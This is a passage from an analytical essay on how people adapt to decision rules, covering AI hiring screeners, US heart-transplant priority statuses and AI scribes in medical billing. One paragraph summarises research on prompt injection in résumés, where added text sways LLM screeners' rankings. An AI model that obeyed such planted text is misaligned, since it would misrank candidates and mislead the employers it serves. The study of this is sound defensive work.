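Applicants who present themselves as more analytical benefit only if the true reward for doing so is more than half of what they believe it to be. If the tool ignores analytical language, the true reward is zero and they have wasted their effort. If it favours intuitive people, the true reward is negative and they also lower their scores.

Drift of this kind can begin on the day an employer announces the tool, before anyone has seen a decision, and it would begin even if the announcement were false. Replacing the model would not reverse it, because the change in behaviour depends on b and not on β. For the same reason, retraining is safer here than it was with the pass mark, since the data do not move again each time the rule changes, as long as the belief stays the same. Retraining still can't recover information lost because some people exaggerate more than others.

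*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 208 people wrote captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Some participants learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the others that a graduate student would. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time, and pasted in text for 20.1% of them, compared with 10.4% in the other group. ChatGPT later graded everyone's captions out of 9, and those who had expected it to judge them averaged 6.05, compared with 6.32 for the other group. They may have misjudged what ChatGPT rewards or tried less hard. People with a human judge reported that a high score made them happier, apart from the money.

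### Changing the belief

If a belief causes the effect, changing the belief should change people's behaviour. Goergen and colleagues tested this with the ranking task. Some of the people who expected an algorithm first wrote down why their assumptions about its strengths might be wrong. Their median total for the analytical attributes was 20, the same as for people who expected a human. The median was 18 for people who expected an algorithm and didn't do the exercise.

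In a second experiment, researchers told some participants that it was wrong to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and asked them to write why it might focus on these. These participants then presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human (medians of 21 and 20), which reversed the direction of the effect. The evidence in both experiments is a little weaker than random assignment would suggest, because many more people dropped out of the groups that had to write something. In the first experiment, 196 people left the writing group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two.

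Rotterdam School of Management advises employers to be open about the criteria their AI uses. This would correct applicants' false beliefs, but it would also tell them what to exaggerate. In Kenya, the standard rules performed worse once people could see them. Involving a human helps only partly: when Goergen and colleagues told people that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision, the median was 19, halfway between the results for an AI alone and a human alone.

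### Validating a tool before applicants know about it

An employer may validate a tool on past applicants who expected a human to read their answers, then use it on people who know an AI will score them. By the rough estimate above, a cut-off of 6 would pass about 3 in 10 people who expect a human and about half of those who expect an AI. The employer could raise the cut-off to select the same number of people, but would not select all the same people.

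Common validation methods can miss the effect of applicants writing differently for an AI. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that earlier studies judged the accuracy of language models in résumé screening by their agreement with human ratings or past hiring decisions. If the past applicants were writing for human readers, good agreement does not show how the tool will perform on people writing for an AI. Employers often cannot avoid this problem by not telling applicants about the AI, since laws in Illinois and New York City require them to disclose AI assessment. But they can validate the tool on applicants who have received the same notice.

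A large field experiment gives some reassurance. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 3,000 applicants for real technology jobs in the United States. They invited most of them to a recorded interview, and told about half of those invited that an AI would evaluate it and the rest that the hiring team would. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then both scored every completed interview. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later. The same difference in recruiters' scores corresponded to 4 points.

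The tool remained informative even though many applicants knew about it. But Avery and colleagues do not compare the answers or scores of people who expected an AI with those of people who expected a human, so the experiment does not show whether knowing about the AI made its scores less accurate.

Applicants can also respond by withdrawing. In the same experiment, completion was 3 percentage points lower when an AI evaluator was announced, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) did find in *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* that involving a language model in evaluation reduced application rates, especially among women. The women they classed as non-competitive received the strongest evaluations from the AI alone, yet applied least often.

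No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the AI assessment effect. The caption experiment is the closest, but it measured effort and quality instead of analytical self-presentation. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* describes a much larger experiment, with 70,000 real applicants, but it compared AI interviewers with human ones, and human recruiters judged all the interviews. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Jabarian told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that AI changes how people express information in an interview, and that this information predicts how well they suit the job. Changes in behaviour can therefore make the data more informative as well as less.

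### Writing applications with a language model

Applicants can now change their text with almost no effort. In April 2023 the platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications and measured how closely the keywords in each letter matched the job post. Using the tool raised this match by 1.31 standard deviations. After its launch, the correlation between this match and employer replies fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' reputations on the platform.

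Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that tailored applications on the same platform predicted successful work before language models spread, but not afterwards. In their simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool's launch, though they consider this result preliminary.

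This is strong evidence that a signal weakens when writing takes little effort, but the readers were human employers. Evidence that applicants write specifically for AI screeners is much weaker. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) reports that nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords in AI interviews, and that some applicants had language models write their answers. People who post about such tricks are not a representative sample, so these accounts do not show how common the tricks are.

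Simulations suggest that applicants could benefit from adapting their résumés to AI screeners. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), three language models chose four candidates from pools of five résumés with human-written summaries and five with AI-written ones. They favoured the AI-written summaries, although the candidates' qualifications were the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao found that changes in wording and layout alone could alter the decisions of open models.

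Any such advantage may shrink as more applicants seek it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) tested résumés with added text meant to influence the screener. The text distorted rankings most when candidates were similar in quality and few used it, and rankings became more resilient as more candidates used it. An employer who tests a screener against one manipulated résumé at a time could therefore overestimate how much the trick will distort rankings once it is common, and an applicant who adopts it late may gain little.

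## Heart-transplant priority rules in the United States since 2018

In the United States, the rules that rank patients for donor hearts take account of the treatment each patient is receiving, so doctors can affect a patient's rank by changing the treatment. That is a more serious change than rewording a job application to suit a screening tool. The rules are fixed criteria written by a committee, not a model learned from data, but they still rest on a prediction, since a patient's priority is meant to reflect the risk of dying without a transplant. A national registry covers everyone on the waiting list, so researchers can compare what doctors did before and after the rules changed in October 2018.

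### From three tiers to six statuses

Until 2018 the list had three tiers, and the top one had become crowded. James and Smith (2024), in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, report that more than half of adult heart transplants in 2014 went to patients in the top tier. Among these patients, mortality on the waiting list ranged from 4.8% for those with an infected implanted heart pump to 35.7% for those on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body does the work of the heart and lungs.

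The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, replaced the tiers with six statuses meant to group patients of similar urgency. Status 1, the most urgent, includes patients on ECMO. Patients could qualify for status 2 if they were on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary balloon on a catheter that inflates and deflates in the body's main artery to help the heart move blood. They could qualify for status 3 if they were on high doses of inotropes, intravenous drugs that help the heart muscle pump. Stable patients with a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump that lets them live at home, dropped to status 4.

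To qualify, a patient with a balloon pump also had to be in cardiogenic shock, a life-threatening condition in which the heart pumps too little blood. OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), a policy notice, lists the thresholds. Within one 24-hour period in the week before the pump went in, the patient had to have a systolic blood pressure below 90, raised pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs, and a cardiac index (the heart's output relative to body size) below 1.8, or below 2.0 if already on inotropes. In emergencies, other evidence was enough, such as CPR within the previous day.

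### A treatment as an input

Doctors tend to move from drugs to devices as a patient gets worse, so the treatment was a reasonable sign of urgency. According to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing for the network's board, the committee checked this before the reform. The committee found that patients on balloon pumps were dying on the waiting list at a rate comparable to that of other patients who would be placed in status 2.

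In 2016, commenters warned that the plan would encourage hospitals to use the pumps to move patients up the list. They pointed out that a balloon pump is easier to insert than some devices that earn a lower status. The committee tightened the criteria in response but kept the pump in status 2. In June 2018, four months before the rules took effect, the network's ethics committee wrote that a physician could raise a patient's priority with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

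Hanff and colleagues, whose work James and Smith review, found little evidence to guide doctors choosing between inotropes and a balloon pump for a patient in shock who could reasonably receive either. The waiting list rules favour the pump, which can qualify the patient for status 2 rather than status 3. Figures in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) imply that patients who met the standard criteria for status 2 received hearts at about three times the rate of those in status 3.

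A doctor who chooses the pump for this reason may be honest and unselfish. The patient has a pump, the form is accurate, and an earlier transplant may save the patient's life. But the choice harms patients further down the list, whom the doctor has probably never met. Audits for false statements, like Colombia's checks on poverty scores, would find nothing wrong, because the input is a decision the doctor was entitled to make.

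### Why balloon pumps became more common

Carmack reports that the share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the reform to nearly 40% after it. James and Smith cite a study that compared roughly the two years before the change with the two years after and found that balloon-pump use before transplant rose by more than 300%. They also review a study by Huckaby and colleagues, which found an increase from 7.0% to 24.9% among people who received transplants between 2013 and 2019.

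Part of this rise would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment, because patients on pumps moved up the list and so received a larger share of the hearts, as the network intended. Data from when patients join the list can help separate this effect from changes in treatment. According to James and Smith, Parker and colleagues found that after the reform, hospitals listed more patients on balloon pumps and ECMO and fewer on inotropes, and that the patients' characteristics did not fully explain the shift.

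Patients who gain little from a balloon pump provide a sharper test. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* (Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues, 2021) studied patients with restrictive cardiomyopathy (a stiff heart muscle), hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened one) or congenital heart disease. These patients tolerate inotropes and temporary devices such as balloon pumps poorly, and the treatments tend to be ineffective. The table gives the share of these patients on a balloon pump between April 2017 and June 2020.

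| Condition | At listing, before | At listing, after | At transplant, before | At transplant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 5.5% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| Hypertrophic | 2.5% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 25.2% |
| Congenital | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.4% | 15.7% |

The increase at listing for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy could be due to chance, but the other increases are unlikely to be. Chouairi and colleagues suggest that the main reason for them may be the higher status rather than any clinical benefit. Critics of the reform had argued that people with these conditions were as likely to die waiting as others with a higher status, but could not qualify for it because the criteria relied on treatments that don't suit them. For some of these patients, a pump of little medical use may have made up for a fault in the rules rather than given them an unfair advantage.

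Changes in medical practice better explain the treatment of other patients. James and Smith describe balloon pumps that surgeons insert near the shoulder instead of the groin, so that patients can walk and exercise while they wait. A doctor might prefer such a pump regardless of the priority rules.

Huckaby and colleagues also found that balloon-pump patients had similar characteristics before and after the reform, which James and Smith take as reassurance against gaming. The similarity makes it less likely that hospitals were putting pumps into people who were barely ill. But we would also expect it if doctors were giving pumps to patients they would previously have treated with inotropes, since those patients may look much like earlier pump patients in a registry. The finding also counts against the idea that pump use grew because patients had become much sicker.

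### How a status loses its meaning

In the network's three-year review in October 2022, patients with balloon pumps were dying on the waiting list at a rate closer to that of status 3 patients than status 2 patients. Hanff and colleagues found a similar pattern among 3,638 status 2 patients, 46% of whom had qualified with a balloon pump.

A change in who gets the pump can produce this result by itself. Suppose that, of every 100 patients, 13 need a pump and have a risk score of 10, while another 27 have a risk score of 3 and would do as well on drugs. If doctors start giving pumps to all 40 instead of only the 13, the average score among pump patients falls from 10 to 5.3, although nobody's condition has changed. A balloon pump in a patient's record is then weaker evidence of urgency than it was before.

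Some doctors who commented on the network's 2023 proposal argued instead that fewer patients on pumps died because the pumps worked. This is plausible, and it shows a problem with using any treatment as a measure of risk, since a good treatment lowers the risk it is supposed to indicate. But it does not easily explain the change over time, because balloon pumps also worked before 2018, when patients on them died about as often as other patients whom the new rules would place in status 2.

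The evidence suggests that doctors responded to the rule, and that many of the additional pumps went to less urgent patients. It does not show how many of those pumps were used to game the rule, because the registry does not record why a doctor chose a treatment.

Doctors also come under more pressure to use the pump as more of their colleagues do. As more patients enter status 2, a patient who stays on inotropes in status 3 has more people ahead in the queue. A doctor who would have been content with drugs in 2018 may then conclude that the patient needs a pump because of the longer queue.

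### Exceptions to the rules

A doctor whose patient does not meet the criteria can request an exception by arguing that the patient's case is as urgent as those of others with the requested status. The 2018 reform was supposed to make such requests rarer by writing the most common reasons for them into the standard criteria. Coemans and colleagues report that the share of transplant recipients who had an exception instead rose from 10% to 32%. An exception is also easier to obtain than a balloon pump, since it requires a form and an argument rather than a procedure.

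Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, say that about 30% to 40% of listings involve status exceptions. In their own data, from October 2018 to May 2025, hospitals requested at least one exception for 11,508 of 30,369 patients. The share of patients with a request ranged from 0% to 100% across hospitals. Regional boards of transplant professionals approved 96.9% of the requests.

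The boards' decisions often came too late to affect whether a patient received a transplant. A patient receives the requested status as soon as the hospital submits the form, but the board typically received the form three days later. Of the 11,508 patients, 3,007 (26%) received a transplant before the board received their request. If the boards took another three days to decide, as Ahn and colleagues estimate, about 43% received a transplant before the decision.

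The boards later denied the requests of 174 of these patients. Of the 86 of them who received hearts in status 2, half would otherwise have been in status 4 and more than a quarter in status 6, the lowest. Ahn and colleagues had full matching records for 163 of the 174 hearts and calculate that these could have been offered to 11,374 other candidates. Each heart could have gone to only one of them, so the harm was smaller than that number suggests. About a third of the candidates passed over received a transplant within six weeks, and 1.4% died or became too ill for one.

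Reviewing requests afterwards may be meant to protect patients who would die during a delay. In *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, an earlier version of the study, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) argue for review in advance and cite livers as an example. Since 2019, a national board has reviewed liver exceptions before they take effect. Decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

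### Whether exception patients are as urgent as others

A high approval rate could mean that the boards approve requests with little scrutiny, or that doctors mostly ask when they have good reason. Coemans and colleagues tested this by following 17,116 patients listed between November 2018 and December 2022. They measured the rate at which patients in each status died or became too ill for a transplant, as a multiple of the rate in status 6.

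| Status | Patients who met the standard criteria | Patients with an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

In statuses 1 and 2, patients with exceptions were at somewhat lower risk than those who met the standard criteria. They were still at far higher risk than standard patients one status below, so moving them down would have made their ranking less accurate. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at higher risk than standard patients. Coemans and colleagues conclude that patients with exceptions were roughly in the right statuses.

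That conclusion is about averages, which can hide a mix of very ill and much healthier patients. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mix in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution among status 1 and 2*, using a 50-point risk score based largely on blood tests. In status 2, 41% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19% of those without. In status 1, the figures were 33% and 2%.

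The status 2 comparison is more informative than the status 1 comparison because the score adds points for ECMO but not for balloon pumps. Of the status 1 patients without exceptions, 72% were on ECMO, so part of their higher score reflects their treatment. The score also predicts death imperfectly, although Fatma and colleagues found it about as accurate for patients with exceptions as for those without.

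The two studies are compatible. Most exceptions in the top statuses went to high-risk patients, which is why the averages look acceptable, but a large minority went to patients whose blood tests suggest they could have waited longer.

### Survival after transplant

Early reports raised the fear that the new rules were sending hearts to people too sick to benefit. In a study reviewed by James and Smith, Cogswell and colleagues estimated that 78% of recipients in the first few months survived for 180 days, compared with 93% under the old rules. Longer follow-up has been more encouraging. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared high-urgency patients from before and after the reform, excluding anyone who had been on ECMO. Three years after transplant, 86% of the earlier group and 85% of the later group were alive. The share who died or deteriorated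 within a year of joining the waitlist fell from 19% to 7%.

These results would be a clear success for the reform if the later patients were sicker, as White and colleagues describe them. But much of their evidence is the increased use of balloon pumps (42% of patients at transplant, up from 12%) and inotropes, the treatments that the rules reward. Measures that doctors do not choose changed little. At listing, typical cardiac output and bilirubin, a blood measure of liver function, were the same in both periods, and the share of patients on a ventilator fell from 7% to 2%.

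The drop in deaths on the waiting list does not show that hearts went to the right people first. The typical wait fell from 71 days to 19, so patients had less time in which they could die waiting, and James and Smith attribute part of the shorter wait to a larger supply of donor hearts. Steady survival after transplant is equally hard to interpret, because it could reflect better care of sicker patients or recipients who were no sicker than before.

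The evidence on ECMO is just as ambiguous. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of transplant recipients on ECMO rose from 1.2% to 6.1% after the policy took effect, while their one-year survival improved from 69% to 84%. These patients also waited less than half as long as before, which may explain the improvement, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have begun using ECMO on patients who were less ill.

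### Tightening the criteria

In December 2023 the network's board approved stricter rules for balloon pumps. A hospital must now show that it first tried inotropes, one at a high dose or two at lower doses, and that the patient remained in shock. To renew the status after 14 days, it must show that it tried and failed to take the patient off the pump while inotropes continued. Emergencies are exempt, as are patients in whom the drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

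The committee had considered moving all balloon-pump patients to status 3, but decided that this would penalise those for whom the pump is the best treatment. It expected doctors to adapt again, so it also applied the new requirement to other heart pumps that go in through a blood vessel, in case hospitals switched to those. It did not change the rules for devices that need major surgery, reasoning that few doctors would put a patient through such an operation to gain a status. In strategic classification terms, the manipulation cost of these devices was already high enough to deter misuse.

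Carmack estimates that between 65% and 83% of the patients who qualified with a balloon pump in the first three years would not have qualified under the new rule. This does not measure how many pumps were unnecessary, because the status 2 form did not ask about inotropes and some patients may have received them without the data showing it. The estimate also holds past behaviour fixed, so it does not predict how many patients will lose status 2, since doctors who know the new rule can try inotropes first. The deployer in the pass-mark example also treated past behaviour as fixed when retraining on the latest data.

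The new rule still depends on treatments that a doctor chooses. It makes qualifying harder, since the patient must first spend time on drugs that may not help and can cause harm. But a doctor who would have inserted a pump to gain priority can now give the required dose and then insert the pump. Whether many will do so is unknown. The network's notice listed the effective date as pending, and no study appears to have measured the rule's effect.

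The 2018 reform lowered the priority of patients with LVADs, and *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* (2025) reports that hospitals then implanted far fewer of the devices. The network has since approved a rule that moves patients up to status 3 after six years on an LVAD and to status 2 after eight. Time on the device is a much harder input to manipulate, because doctors can't speed it up, but patients and hospitals objected that the wait is too long given the risk of complications.

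Coemans and colleagues propose relying more on objective measurements, as France has done since 2018. The French score is based on kidney function, bilirubin, a blood marker of heart strain and whether the patient is on ECMO. A doctor can't easily make a blood test look worse without harming the patient. The score still includes one treatment, ECMO, because patients on it are more likely to die.

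## Clinical notes, AI scribes and insurers' billing checks

Adding a diagnosis to a patient's record requires only a few words, so it is easier than giving a patient a balloon pump to gain priority for a heart transplant. In the United States, recorded diagnoses help determine how much money a hospital, clinic or insurer receives. Many American hospitals now use AI tools that draft clinical notes and search records for diagnoses to bill. Insurers argue that these tools have raised bills without any change in care. Hospitals reply that the tools record real illnesses that busy clinicians used to leave out.

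### How a note becomes a payment

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, converts the speech to text, and uses a language model to draft a note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) emphasises that each stage reshapes the material, so the draft is not a direct record of the visit. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before signing it. A medical coder, often with the help of another AI tool, then reads the note and the rest of the patient's record and chooses the standard codes for the insurance claim.

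An office visit gets a code from level 1 to level 5, and insurers pay more for higher levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on how long the visit took or how complex the medical decisions were, so a note that covers three conditions can support a higher level than a note that covers one. For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay a fixed price based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many DRGs have tiers, and a single secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move the patient into a tier that pays more.

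Diagnoses also affect a member's risk score in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers provide public health coverage, mainly to older people. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, which is higher if the member's diagnoses predict higher costs. Visit levels and DRG tiers follow written rules, but the risk score comes from a statistical model fitted to past spending. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief* that the extra money goes to the insurer, and clinicians benefit only if their contracts give them a share. An insurer can therefore gain from fewer diagnoses on the claims it pays and from more diagnoses in its Medicare members' records.

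Coding intensity is the average severity or complexity of the billing codes recorded for a group of patients. Before AI, hospitals could raise it by employing staff to search charts for conditions that doctors had treated but not listed. *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity* (Dashevsky, 2026) describes this work as labour-intensive and inconsistent. Software can do it for every patient, which brings the manipulation cost of one more diagnosis close to zero. Dashevsky, a physician, adds that most physicians sign the note but never see the final codes. A hospital that buys such a tool can therefore change thousands of claims without any clinician deciding to do so.

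The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) describes the effect on health spending as uncertain and notes that few independent studies have checked the tools' accuracy. It is a short technology briefing, and GAO states that it is not an audit.

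### Office visits

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Trilliant, which advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, used insurance claims from 2018 to 2024. The share of visits coded at the two highest levels rose in all six systems, by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones.

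These figures are weak evidence of AI's effect because the study had no comparison group. The rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, in the middle of the period, and scribes became common only towards its end. Trilliant had earlier found that coding also intensified across US physician offices in general, where the share of visits at level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. But inflated coding does not require a conspiracy. If vendors compete to increase their customers' revenue, as Trilliant acknowledges some do, unrelated hospitals could end up with similar software and similar errors.

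A study at the University of California, San Francisco did have a comparison group. It followed 1,565 physicians through 1.2 million visits, according to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). Physicians who used scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units (Medicare's measure of physicians' work) a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week. Medicare assigns a typical follow-up visit between 1.3 and 1.9 units, so more than half of the increase may have come from extra visits rather than higher codes. The researchers could not determine whether the rest reflected additional services, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

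Reports from individual health systems show larger gains. One system earned $1,004 more per provider each month, about four times the San Francisco figure, according to a Peterson Health Technology Institute report described in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). At Riverside Health in Virginia, physicians' billed work rose by 11%, and the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14%. Both figures come from Riverside's own analysis, published by Abridge, which sells it the scribe. A Riverside representative told Healthcare Brew that clinicians used to write notes from memory long after an appointment, so they forgot some of what they had discussed and did not bill for it.

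### Hospital stays

The largest estimate comes from insurers. In *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher ...*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about a third of Americans, says that up to $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI. The total consists of roughly $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The estimate covers the three years to March 2025, according to *Payer study* (2026), an article from HFMA, a professional association for hospital finance staff.

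Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) present the hospital part of the analysis in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. They work with Blue Health Intelligence, the association's data partner, and used claims from plans with about 62 million members. They estimated the cost by comparing spending in 2024–25 with what it would have been if the share of stays coded as complex had remained at its 2022–23 level. This method removes the effect of price changes, but it would count any real increase in illness as coding intensity.

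The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. Wennberg and colleagues suggest that AI tools contributed to this gap, but they grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew rather than by whether they used AI, so the groups would differ in growth even if AI had no effect.

The timing isn't clear evidence of an effect of AI either. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022–23 as a baseline before hospitals adopted much AI, yet the share of complex stays at the fast-growing hospitals rose by 4.6 points between the second quarters of 2022 and 2023. It rose by 3.7 points over the following year, then by 4.7 points in the next nine months. That faster rise could be an effect of AI or an uneven trend. Wennberg and colleagues also cite earlier research that found hospitals coding more severe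 illness between 2012 and 2019, without AI of this kind.

A second insurer analysis, from September 2026, put the added cost to Blue Cross plans at $942 million between 2023 and 2025. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. *BCBSA* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that about 70% of this cost came from secondary diagnoses. The insurers think AI can detect these easily because a single lab value may be enough to suggest one. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) quotes Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, who conceded "an element of correct coding" but thought it more likely that the technology was enabling upcoding, which means billing for a more severe condition or a more complex service than the facts support.

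### Testing the two explanations on anaemia

The most detailed evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. Heavy bleeding can leave a woman with too few red blood cells, and a code for this can move her hospital stay into a higher-paying tier. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where use of the code grew by more than 30% with the other hospitals.

| | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
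|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Blood transfusion is a common treatment for serious cases. At the fast-growing hospitals, the share of maternity patients with the code tripled, while the share who received a transfusion rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that coding changed more than patients' health did.

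That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the new codes were false. Shawn Stack of HFMA points out that doctors treat many cases of anaemia with iron or observation instead of a transfusion. The cases that doctors previously forgot to record were probably the milder ones, which need no transfusion. Transfusions would therefore stay flat whether the hospitals had started recording real but mild anaemia or billing for anaemia that patients did not have.

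The hospitals' starting points offer some support for the first explanation. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals used the code about half as often as the others, which suggests that they had been missing cases. But selecting hospitals for rapid growth also tends to pick out those that started low. Catching up with the others would explain a rise from 4.0% to 8.2%, about half of the increase. It would not explain the further rise to 12.3%, although the other hospitals may have been missing cases too.

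A hospital could also produce a sudden jump without AI, by assigning documentation staff to review maternity charts. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that some hospitals' documentation teams do not review these charts, and that the teams reviewing them often record this kind of anaemia, especially after caesareans.

One Blue Cross plan's audit of maternity cases gives more direct evidence of false codes. The audited hospital system had some of the fastest growth in complex coding in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of its maternity patients with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. The auditors found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria.

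If the audited cases were typical, at least 18.8% of the system's maternity patients in 2024 had an anaemia code that the criteria did not support. Unsupported codes would then account for at least three quarters of the increase since 2022, even if every code in 2022 was also unsupported. Up to 4.7% of patients in 2024 had a valid code, compared with at most 2.9% in 2022, so the system may also have recorded more real anaemia.

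The audit cannot settle the wider dispute. An insurer conducted it with its own obstetrician, at a health system that stood out for its growth. Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many cases the audit included or whether the health system used AI. The audit also covered only patients with the code. To find out how many real cases hospitals used to miss, auditors would also need to examine older charts without it.

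The next table sets out what different kinds of evidence should look like under each explanation.

| Evidence | If notes became more complete | If codes became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Transfusions | Little change | Little change |
| Blood tests of newly coded patients | Mostly meet the criteria for anaemia | Often do not |
| Older charts without the code | Contain many missed cases | Contain few |
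| Diagnoses that do not affect payment | Also become more common | Change little |

The most convincing study would collect this evidence before and after hospitals adopted AI, compare them with hospitals that didn't, and not tell reviewers which group each chart came from. Recordings of visits would also help. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, but GAO warns that some tools do not store recordings or transcripts.

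### Other explanations from hospitals

The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients really are sicker, because the population is aging and simpler care has moved out of hospitals. This may explain part of the general rise in complex stays, but not why the anaemia code tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

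The association has a stronger point about insurers' motives. It cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025. This record is a reason to want an independent audit of insurers' claims about hospitals, though it does not make those claims wrong.

### Accurate codes can still make prices wrong

A payment rate can become too high even if every new code is correct. Suppose that of every 100 women who give birth in a hospital, 4 have severe anaemia, which adds $3,000 to the cost of each woman's care, and 8 have mild anaemia, which adds $300. Doctors have always recorded only the severe cases, so insurers pay an extra $3,000 for each anaemia code.

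When a scribe helps the hospital record all 12 cases, the hospital receives $36,000 for care that costs an extra $14,400. The notes are now more accurate, but the price was based on patients sicker than the average woman who now has the code. In the terms of the balloon pump example, the code has become a weaker sign of severity, although nobody has lied.

Insurers could correct this by cutting the payment to $1,200 per code. But a hospital without a scribe, which still records only the 4 severe cases, would receive $4,800 instead of $12,000 for the same patients. Dai and colleagues expect late adopters to miss the temporary gains and then be paid at the rates insurers lowered in response to earlier adopters. They worry particularly about small practices and clinics that serve poor patients. Once many competitors use scribes, a hospital may need one just to keep its income from falling.

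### Automatic downcoding

Insurers can also downcode individual claims, which means paying for a lower level of service than the clinician billed. In October 2025 Cigna, a large US insurer, introduced a policy that automatically downcodes some office visits billed at levels 4 and 5. The policy applies to physicians who Cigna thinks consistently bill these levels for simple problems, such as an earache or a sore throat (Cantrell 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna pays these claims one level lower, and the physician can contest the decision by sending in the medical record.

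Cigna expected the policy to leave almost 99% of its clinicians unaffected at first. A spokesperson put the average reduction at $50 a visit, according to a STAT article reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Accounts conflict on how widely the policy took effect. MSMS, a Michigan medical society, reported that the policy began on 1 October, while the American Academy of Sleep Medicine announced that Cigna had agreed to a temporary pause. Cantrell mentions a pause only in California.

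Under the policy, Cigna judges a claim mainly by its diagnosis codes, without first reading the note. This saves money, but it can penalise a doctor who also manages a patient's diabetes and depression during a visit for a sore throat. It also gives clinicians a new rule to adapt to. A doctor could list the diabetes first, either because that might describe the visit more fairly or to avoid the reduction, and Cigna could not tell which from the claim alone. Both MSMS and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine complained that Cigna had not disclosed the criteria that trigger a reduction. As in Kenya, this secrecy makes gaming harder but also prevents honest people from knowing how they are judged.

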